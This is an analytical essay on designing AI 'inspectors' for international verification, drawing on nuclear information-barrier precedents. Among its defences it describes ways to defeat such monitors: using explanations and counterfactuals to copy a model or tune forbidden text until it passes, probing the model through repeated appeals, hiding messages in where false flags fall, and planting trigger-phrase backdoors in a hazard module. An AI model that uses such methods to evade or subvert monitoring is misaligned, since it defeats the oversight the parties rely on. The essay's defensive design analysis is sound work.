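A score from 0 to 100 can carry 6.7 bits, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no verdict. A written reason of 300 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, could carry up to about 4,700 bits. A thousand such reasons could carry nearly 600 kilobytes, and any of them might state the dangerous fact outright.

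Scores also make it easier to work out how a model decides. Suppose an inspector were a simple formula that multiplied each of d inputs by a weight and added the results to a constant. Then d + 1 exact scores on suitable inputs would be enough to solve for every weight and the constant. A verdict would show only whether the total was above or below a threshold.

Some explanations give this information away directly. A gradient explanation lists how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. For a simple formula like this one, a single gradient contains all the weights. In the experiment with handwritten digits, ten gradients were as useful to the copier as 1,000 labels. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports that explanations let attackers copy models with fewer queries.

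The most dangerous explanation an inspector can give may be a counterfactual, a similar input that would have received a different verdict. Oksuz and colleagues report an attack that used 1,000 queries with counterfactuals to build a copy that agreed with the original classifier about 93% of the time. A counterfactual from an inspector would also show the host how to edit a forbidden document so that it passes and, in reverse, which change turns permitted work into forbidden work.

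Not every explanation helps an attacker, though. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied five kinds of classifier trained on tables of data. Lists of the most influential columns gave the copier no consistent advantage over picking columns at random. Explanations that included cut-off values for each column raised the copy's agreement with the original by up to 41 percentage points. But the cut-offs came from background data, not from the model, so an attacker with similar data could calculate them without an explanation.

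Magara and colleagues then built an attack that used no explanations. On data with continuous values, it scored seven points higher than an earlier attack that used them. Their attacker could see the probability the classifier gave to each category, which an inspector would hide. Withholding the reasons is therefore not enough, and the inspector must also withhold its scores and limit how many questions anyone can ask.

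Some evaluators need more than a verdict, for example to check whether a developer has really removed hazardous knowledge from a model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes letting them measure a model's internals through a standard interface, with a controlled exit that limits how much information leaves. The proposal describes the underlying secure hardware as ready for use, but the measuring interface still has to be built and tested.

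### An accusation without reasons

An inspector that hides its reasons can accuse a host of breaking a treaty without saying how. An innocent host can't correct a misunderstanding it doesn't know about, and a guilty one can plausibly say that the machine made a mistake.

*Auditor-in-a-Box* (Rinberg, 2026) describes a demonstration intended to make such accusations open to challenge. An open language model runs in a secure enclave and follows a plan that both parties have signed. The plan lists the inputs, every prompt and piece of code, and the outputs each party will receive. An ordinary program can restrict the output to one bit per run. A companion paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, adds that the enclave never runs a question outside the agreed scope, and that changing the scope requires new signatures from both parties.

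In the worked example, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them concern work. The enclave checks that the question fits the plan. It then classifies the conversations, checks the result for personal details and very small groups, and releases the totals.

A party that thinks the model has wrongly flagged it can appeal in two ways. It can make a small correction to its data, such as fixing a typo, and show that the flag disappears. Or it can propose a second question whose answer clears it, for instance by showing that what looked like a public figure's name is an internal product name. The enclave evaluates both kinds of appeal under signed prompts, so neither party can use an appeal to extract extra data. Rinberg argues that only a wrongly accused party will have such evidence, so designers can make the model more sensitive and let appeals correct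 the false alarms.

That argument is much weaker for an inspector with a hazard module. A host that doesn't know the reason for a flag has to guess what to correct, and a correction that removes the flag gives it a counterfactual, a change that reverses the verdict. The host could appeal repeatedly to learn exactly what the inspector does and doesn't flag.

Rinberg proposes handling repeated appeals with a public ledger that the enclave can add to but nobody can delete from. It records rejected questions and all appeals, successful or not. An honest party should occasionally win an appeal, while a party testing the boundary accumulates failures. This is a good deterrent against a host that needs many attempts, but the host keeps whatever it learned before someone noticed the pattern.

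The ledger can also leak information. When an appeal succeeds, the model writes a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." Five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry 78 bits, far more than the verdict under appeal. If the model had to pick from 16 standard summaries, each would carry at most four bits.

Appeals for the biology data centre would be safer if they went to a few human experts whom both sides trust. The experts would see the document and the inspector's reasons, but release only a second verdict. The drug companies would have to accept that someone outside the developer reads their results, though only for disputed documents.

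The demonstration runs example plans in a real enclave, but it isn't ready for secrets. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see both sides' data, and no hostile party has seriously tried to break it. It also contains no hazard knowledge. Because its model is public, either party can practise on a copy until it finds text that misleads the model. Rinberg suggests choosing at random among several models during the run, so that misleading text has to work on all of them, and letting each party add a secret filter that looks for such text.

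### Secrets sent through false accusations

A secret hazard module is harder to practise against than a public model, but its builders could have trained it to flag a harmless document whenever the host's data shows that the host uses a particular technique. The inspecting side would know what the flag meant and so learn that the host uses the technique, even if the host later won its appeal.

A single verdict on the whole collection reveals at most one bit. The inspector reveals more if the inspecting side learns which documents it flagged. One false flag could be on any of 10,000 documents, so its position can carry 13 bits. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the positions of the 100 or so false flags could carry about 800 bits, enough for three 256-bit encryption keys. Nobody who expected that many errors would find the false flags suspicious.

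The host could ask to settle appeals before the inspecting side sees any verdict. That would keep many false accusations from carrying a message, but it would also let the host see the verdicts privately, which it needs for a search. The host could also delay a true accusation by appealing for as long as the rules allow.

A majority vote avoids that trade-off. Five auditing companies in different countries could each build a model, and a simple program in the enclave would release an accusation only if at least three models flagged the document. One rigged model could change the result only when the other four split two against two. If each of those four wrongly flags 1% of permitted documents, and their errors are independent, they would split this way on about six permitted documents in 10,000.

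The five models' errors won't be fully independent if the companies train them on the same papers. Three companies could also collude, or build on the same core without noticing that someone had tampered with it. And if every model needs its own hazard module, five companies instead of one have to handle hazard documents, which gives thieves more places to steal them from. The program should keep the vote count secret, because a count from zero to five works like a score.

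*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related check on a host's network traffic. The better a permitted computation predicts what the host sends, the less room the host has for hidden messages. The same reasoning could apply to verdicts, though the proposal doesn't cover them. If four models reach the same verdict, the fifth can't use the released result to send a message. When the models disagree, the enclave could withhold the verdict and refer the document to the experts who hear appeals. The experts would have to read every disputed document, because one might contain a violation that only one model recognised.

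## Who builds the sealed part, holds its keys and may open it

Protected hardware and narrow verdicts help only if both sides trust the people who decide what the hazard module should catch, train it and approve each use of its key. The closest precedent is the information barrier in nuclear arms control, a device that measures one side's secrets and shows the other side only a simple result. Rival governments have tried for decades to agree on such a device.

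### Checking a warhead without looking inside

*Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012) describes a 1967 test of how much access American inspectors would need. The inspectors judged 72 objects, 40 of them real weapons and 32 fakes. With the least access they were right less than half the time, which is worse than calling every object real. With the most access they were right about 80% of the time. But even the least intrusive inspection would have revealed many classified details of weapon design, according to a 1969 report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*.

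Information barriers are meant to avoid this trade-off, and *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. An attribute system checks whether quantities such as the rate of gamma rays fall within agreed ranges. If the ranges are narrow, a pass reveals details of the design, and if they are wide, a fake can pass. A template system compares the object with a stored measurement of a reference weapon, which inspectors might pick at random from the host's stockpile. That measurement is itself secret, and Anderson and colleagues report that a 1997 American study proposed keeping it under a double lock, so that neither side could reach it without the other.

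A hashed list of forbidden DNA works like a set of templates, while a hazard module is closer to an attribute system, except that nobody can write down its attributes.

The largest effort to build such a device was the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wanted the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, lists the three attributes the parties chose. The object had to contain plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be 0.1 or less, as in weapons material, and the mass had to exceed an agreed minimum. Inspectors would see only whether the object passed or failed.

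After nearly 200 meetings, the American and Russian governments ended the initiative without putting it into practice. The participants had not settled how inspectors could be sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment, or what would happen if the equipment detected a problem.

### Who handles the device last

An information barrier needs both certification, which assures the host that no secret will escape, and authentication, which assures the inspecting side that the result is true. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, stresses that both apply to the whole system, not only the hardware.

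MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) point out in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that either demand is fairly easy to meet alone. The demands clash because both sides want to be the last to handle the device. Whoever has it last could tamper with it: the host could add a switch that always turns on the green light, or the inspecting side could add a sensor that records the secrets.

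The Trilateral Initiative considered having either the IAEA or the two states build the device. If the IAEA built it, the states would have to review it, which Cliff and colleagues say might take 18 months. Mayhew, in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that a state might reject the device without giving a reason, or never return it. If the states built several copies, the IAEA could take one away to examine, and seal the rest. The participants thought the second option more workable.

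MacArthur and colleagues turned the idea into a full procedure. Both sides design the device together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspecting side randomly picks one to use and at least one more to take home and take apart. Any spares stay under joint seal. The two sides test the chosen device together before the inspection. The host doesn't mind which copy is used because it has approved them all, and the random choice keeps it from knowing in advance which one to rig.

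Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspecting side uses one and dissects three. If the host rigs two, the chance that the inspecting side uses one rigged copy and doesn't dissect the other is 2/10 × 6/9, or about 13%. Rigging more or fewer copies wouldn't improve the host's chances, and rigging two carries a 53% risk that at least one of them is dissected. These figures assume that dissection reveals any tampering and that nobody touches the copies after the selection. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the process can be cumbersome and expensive.

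### What the prototypes achieved

American and Russian scientists kept working on the trilateral design after 2002. According to Smith's *AVNG*, the United States paid for the resulting prototype, the AVNG, and a Russian nuclear institute built it. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes how the prototype performed over three days in Sarov, Russia, in June 2009.

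The AVNG had a secure mode, which showed only red and green lights, and an open mode, which displayed all the data. Open mode worked only on containers with special grooves, which marked their contents as unclassified. Each afternoon, the American observers watched videos of that morning's measurements in a conference room elsewhere on the site. To check that the videos were genuine, they supplied objects that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera. They also chose one of the plutonium samples.

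The lights were correct every time, including for an imitation source that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The system shut itself down when someone opened a door in secure mode. The operators also filled in the grooves on one container and measured the same plutonium again in secure mode. This check was useful because a rigged device could give correct results in open mode and false ones in secure mode.

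The demonstration left out the hardest case, a fourth plutonium source with a mass of 2 kilograms and an isotopic ratio of 0.10, exactly at both thresholds. The scientists had made this source, but Kondratov and colleagues do not list it among the measurements. Mayhew notes that the IAEA would still have had to authenticate the device for itself.

Britain and Norway began work on a simpler barrier in 2007, and each built a prototype from a joint design. They started with radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, which let both teams discuss every technical problem freely, according to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*. Inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and then examine the one it removed. After a measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

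By 2014 the teams had tested the barrier on real plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the barrier could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but that the teams were still working out how to interpret its results for an unknown object at a working site.

In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, with Norwegians playing the inspectors, secrecy around the device caused as much trouble as the device itself. The host withheld the building plans and wouldn't explain how it made its containers, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether someone could defeat their seals or fool their detector. They left without an inspection strategy. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that states ask why each fact is secret, because they may be able to exchange some of them. An AI developer could cause the same problem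 by refusing to explain how it stores and prepares its training data, however good the AI inspector is.

### Old chips and zero-knowledge measurements

Building a device from parts designed before the dispute can make it easier to trust. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) describes a radiation detector that uses the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, and stores sensitive information only on punched cards. The chip's designers could not have expected it to be used to measure warheads, so it is unlikely to contain a backdoor for that purpose.

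A 6502 can address 64 kilobytes of memory, and the 800-million-weight core described earlier takes up about 25,000 times as much. But an old or very simple chip could do the inspector's simplest jobs, such as blocking every output except the two permitted verdicts. According to Anderson and colleagues, British weapons scientists similarly favour short, purpose-written software that both sides can check, ideally with a mathematical proof that it is correct.

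Another approach is never to record the secret. FAS describes a 2014 proposal by Glaser and others for a zero-knowledge measurement, which shows that an object matches a reference warhead and reveals nothing else. The host secretly preloads each detector with the difference between an agreed total and the count that a real warhead would produce. Suppose the total is 1,000 and the secret count at one spot is 300. The host preloads 700, so a real warhead gives a reading of 1,000 there, as it does at every other spot. An object that produces only 250 at that spot gives a reading of 950. To stop the host from preloading detectors to suit a fake, the inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the object under test.

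In tests of a related method, fakes with the wrong isotopes were easier to catch than fakes with the wrong arrangement of materials, according to a physicist quoted in iConnect007's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb*. Inspectors also need to be confident that the reference warhead is real.

No treaty had used any of these systems by April 2026, according to Mayhew and colleagues. Politics explains part of this, but Glaser wrote in 2018 that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system. This record is discouraging because the devices only had to recognise plutonium. Zero-knowledge measurement also won't transfer to an AI inspector's hardest task, recognising a dangerous paper unlike anything on file, because there is no reference to compare the paper with.

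### A black box with a secret key

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported as early as 2011 on the possible use of information barriers in verifying controls on biological weapons, according to NTI's reading list *Information Protection & Information Barriers*. But a hazard module breaks two of MacArthur and colleagues' design rules: neither side may supply a black box, and the device may contain no secret keys.

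Both sides in a warhead inspection can study the whole inspection device, so only the warhead is secret, whereas in the biology data centre the module is secret too. Random selection also helps less in the data centre. The inspecting side could still use it to check the servers, but it doesn't help with the weights, because every copy is the same and nobody can find a trap by reading them.

Gloria Z leaves open whether a model's weights can stay private without making it impossible to audit. The open loader described earlier helps a lot with certification, because it releases only an agreed answer, but it helps little with authentication, because whether the verdict is true depends on the weights.

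The most direct of four partial remedies is to let a few cleared reviewers from each side study the module. The British programme considered such "privileged inspectors" for warheads and rejected them as incompatible with national security, according to Anderson and colleagues. The case for them is stronger in biology, where both states probably have experts who already know much of the material.

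Reviewers would learn more from the training documents than from the weights. They could also watch the training, or repeat it and compare the results. Repeating it would be most practical for an adapter on a frozen core, which takes little compute to train. The builders would have to fix the order of every calculation, because small rounding differences can otherwise produce different weights. The reviewers would still remember the hazardous knowledge afterwards, so there should be few of them.

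The two sides can also test the module on agreed samples, much as the Americans watched the AVNG measure known plutonium. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes an American test of another barrier in which the Russian visitors picked the sample for a repeat measurement. Letting the sceptical side choose makes it harder to prepare a device for the test. But as with planted documents, the two sides can openly share only harmless samples.

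A published hash of the module's weights proves that the module in use is the one the reviewers saw. A short hazard list is easy to guess from its hash, so the builders should add a long random number to the list before hashing it. Hashes show only that nothing has changed, so they are useless if the module gave dishonest answers from the start.

Finally, the two sides could build separate modules. But the host could use its module to block every accusation if both modules had to agree, and the inspecting side could use its own to accuse anyone if one were enough. The majority vote of five described earlier works better, as long as neither side controls the builders.

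### Traps in the weights

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A builder working secretly for the host could train the module to clear any document containing a certain five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10^23 such phrases, so testing won't find the right one by luck. A builder working for the inspecting side could use a trigger to send the coded false accusations described earlier.

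Reviewers might notice an odd phrase that recurs in the training documents, but only if they see everything used in training. A public model in the enclave could also reword each document before the module read it, which would destroy a trigger that depended on exact wording. But rewording might remove the technical detail that made a document dangerous, and it wouldn't stop a trigger based on a topic.

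Random selection becomes useful again if the modules come from different builders. Suppose five builders each train one module, and the inspecting side picks one at random after the host has committed to its data. A host that had bribed one builder would have only a one-in-five chance of getting the module that recognised its trigger. The drawback, as with the majority vote, is that more builders handle hazard documents.

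Anderson and colleagues mention that the British programme has also worked with Aberdeen University on using a neural network as an information barrier for gamma-ray measurements. Even that network, which is also opaque, would be harder to authenticate than a short program, and a language model is far larger.

### Five powers that need not go together

Control of the module consists of five powers, and different bodies could hold them.

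| Power | How a holder could misuse it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what counts as a hazard | Adding a rival's legal research, or leaving out an ally's weapons work | Both sides approve every category by name |
| Training the module | Planting a backdoor or keeping a copy | Cleared reviewers watch the training |
| Holding the keys | Opening the module outside an inspection | Several keyholders must agree |
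| Updating the module | Hiding a new target or a backdoor in a routine fix | The new version has to pass all the old tests |
| Switching the module off | Stopping an inspection that is about to find something | Both sides learn of every stop and must discuss it |

Different organizations already hold the first two powers in the case of the classifier for nuclear questions, since a US agency wrote the risk indicators and Anthropic built the classifier. Each has some check on the other, but both are American, so this arrangement would not reassure a Chinese host.

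Quiet additions to the hazard list would be especially hard to notice. Suppose the inspecting side added a rival company's new way of making vaccines to the biology module. The verdict would still be "outside the agreement", and the host wouldn't know why. The simplest protection is legal. Mayhew and colleagues explain that inspection protocols usually forbid everything they do not explicitly allow. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to the module, so that hazards outside the named categories could never count as violations.

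To enforce that rule, the keyholders could require a comparison before approving an update. An enclave would run the old and new modules on the same 10,000 permitted documents and release only the number of verdicts that changed. If the update had secretly banned a method that appears in one document in a thousand, about ten verdicts would change, but the comparison would miss the ban if none of the documents contained the method. The host knows best which of its research a rival might target, so it should be able to add some of its own permitted documents in encrypted form. The keyholders should limit how often it does this, because it could use the counts to learn what the module looks for.

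Switching off the inspector needs a different rule, because the host can always cut the power. The agreement can treat an unexplained shutdown as a failed inspection. The two sides also need a private forum to discuss such shutdowns. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the 2019 collapse of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty partly to the parties' failure to make full use of its dispute-resolution commission, and they warn that public accusations tend to become fixed positions.

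### Who could be in charge

The host has the best claim to control the hardware. It has to keep its own site safe, and Anderson and colleagues report that the British programme assumed the host would supply all the equipment. That can work for a radiation detector that inspectors are free to take apart. But a host that controlled the hazard module would defeat the module's purpose, because it could practise against the module until its violations passed inspection.

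A single state could act faster than any committee, and it may already have weapons experts, secure laboratories and laws against leaking secrets. Giving one state control is probably the best arrangement for inspecting companies on its own territory, because courts can hear complaints about misuse. A rival state has no such protection and has good reason to suspect that the module will spy or make false accusations.

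Few besides AI developers know how to train such a module. But a developer may be inspecting a competitor or facing inspection itself, and its government can pressure it. Developers are therefore better suited to training the module under supervision than to choosing the hazards or holding the keys.

An international body would look more neutral and could gain experience across many inspections. But its staff would come from many countries, including some that should not have the hazard knowledge. The Trilateral Initiative faced this problem with the IAEA. Cliff and colleagues explain that the ban on helping other states acquire nuclear weapons logically extends to sharing weapon designs with an international agency, which is why the agency's inspectors could see only a pass or a fail. An international body could run AI inspections the same way, using a sealed module that its own staff couldn't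 read.

If several parties share the keys, nobody has to trust any single party completely. But sharing the keys covers only one of the five powers, so honest keyholders can't repair a module that a dishonest builder trained.

For rival states, the best arrangement is probably to divide the roles among several parties. Both states would approve the hazard categories, a developer would train the module in front of cleared reviewers, an international body would run the inspections, and separate keyholders would decide when to open the module. This process would be slow and expensive, and they would have to repeat it for every update.

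### Any three of five

A three-of-five scheme, like the one SecureDNA can use for its hazard list, gives each of five keyholders a share of the module's key. The standard method treats the key as a number, s, picks two random numbers, a and b, and gives keyholder number i the value:

f(i) = s + a·i + b·i²

If s = 7, a = 2 and b = 3, the shares are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three keyholders can find its value at zero, which is the key. The first three would calculate:

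s = 3·12 − 3·23 + 40 = 7

For every possible key, a different curve passes through the same two points. Real schemes use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

Any three of the five keyholders can open the module, and any three can block it by refusing, since only two shares are then left. More generally, if opening takes t of n keyholders, blocking takes n − t + 1. A four-of-five scheme would be harder to abuse, but any two keyholders could stop every inspection. With a double lock like the one in the 1997 study, either side could stop every inspection alone.

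If each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of being hacked or bribed, the chance that at least three of the five are compromised is 0.86%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. The scheme also protects against accidents, since it still works if any two shares are lost. The chances won't be independent if the keyholders use the same software or answer to the same government.

The choice of keyholders therefore matters as much as the number. If each rival state held two shares and a neutral party held one, either state could open the module by persuading the neutral party. If each rival held one share and three neutral parties held the rest, a state would need to persuade two of them. The three neutral parties could also open the module together without either rival. The host keeps a separate key to its own data, so even if the module were opened, nobody could inspect that data without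 the host's consent.

### What the keyholders can't see

If three officials combined their shares of a split key on a laptop, whoever controlled the laptop would have the whole key. Each keyholder should instead encrypt their share directly to the enclave, which combines the shares and later erases the key. An enclave should also generate the key, so that no person ever sees it whole.

Keyholders can still misuse a properly run scheme. Three of them could agree to open the module and run it on their own research plans to find out which would work as weapons. To prevent this, each keyholder could release a share only for a particular inspection, under a jointly signed plan like the one described earlier, which would also name the module version. The enclave would report every opening to all five, so the two honest keyholders would at least learn what the other three had done.

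The keyholders must also understand what they are approving. In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, Johnston and Warner use "security theater" to mean measures that look secure but do little to stop a determined adversary. They report finding it often, including in nuclear safeguards. Five officials approving a hash they can't interpret would be another example. Each keyholder needs technical staff who can check the hash against the reviewed version, and must be free to refuse approval.

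However the keys are arranged, they can't stop the builders from keeping a copy of the weights, or from keeping the documents and training a new module later. Training the module inside an enclave or a guarded room would give the builders fewer chances to copy the weights, but someone would still have had to collect and read the documents.

### The chip maker's key

The keyholders release their shares because an attestation shows that the enclave is genuine, so someone who could forge an attestation could collect the shares without bribing anybody. Gloria Z points out that the signatures on attestations ultimately depend on keys that AMD, Intel and Nvidia created. Anyone who has a chip's secret key, or can get a maker to certify a false key, can in principle sign any attestation without having the chip.

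All three companies are American, which is a greater problem when the inspecting side isn't. Suppose China supplied a hazard module for use in an American data centre. If the US government obtained a chip maker's signing key, it could forge an attestation, steal the module and invent the verdicts. If the United States inspected a Chinese data centre, the Chinese host would worry more about a hidden function in the chip that sent its data out. The host could limit that danger by controlling every cable that left the room.

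Gloria Z thinks relying only on chipmakers from one country is probably unacceptable. The two sides could run the inspector on chips from two countries and accept a verdict only when both machines agreed. This would make a verdict much harder to forge, but the module would be on two kinds of chip, and a thief would need to break only one.

Open chip designs would help both sides. Gloria Z lists several projects that publish security chip designs, including OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, and some of these designs are already in commercial products. Buyers still can't easily check that a factory followed the published design. They could choose chips at random and dissect them, as with warhead detectors, but a modern processor has billions of transistors. Dissection also can't reveal whether the maker's signing key was stolen, because the theft leaves no mark on the chip.

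For the most sensitive inspections, the keyholders could use physical checks as well as the signature. Their representatives could watch a randomly chosen machine being installed in a jointly guarded room, load the agreed software together and deliver their key shares by hand. A machine elsewhere could then not obtain the shares with a forged attestation, but a hidden flaw in the chip could still compromise the system.
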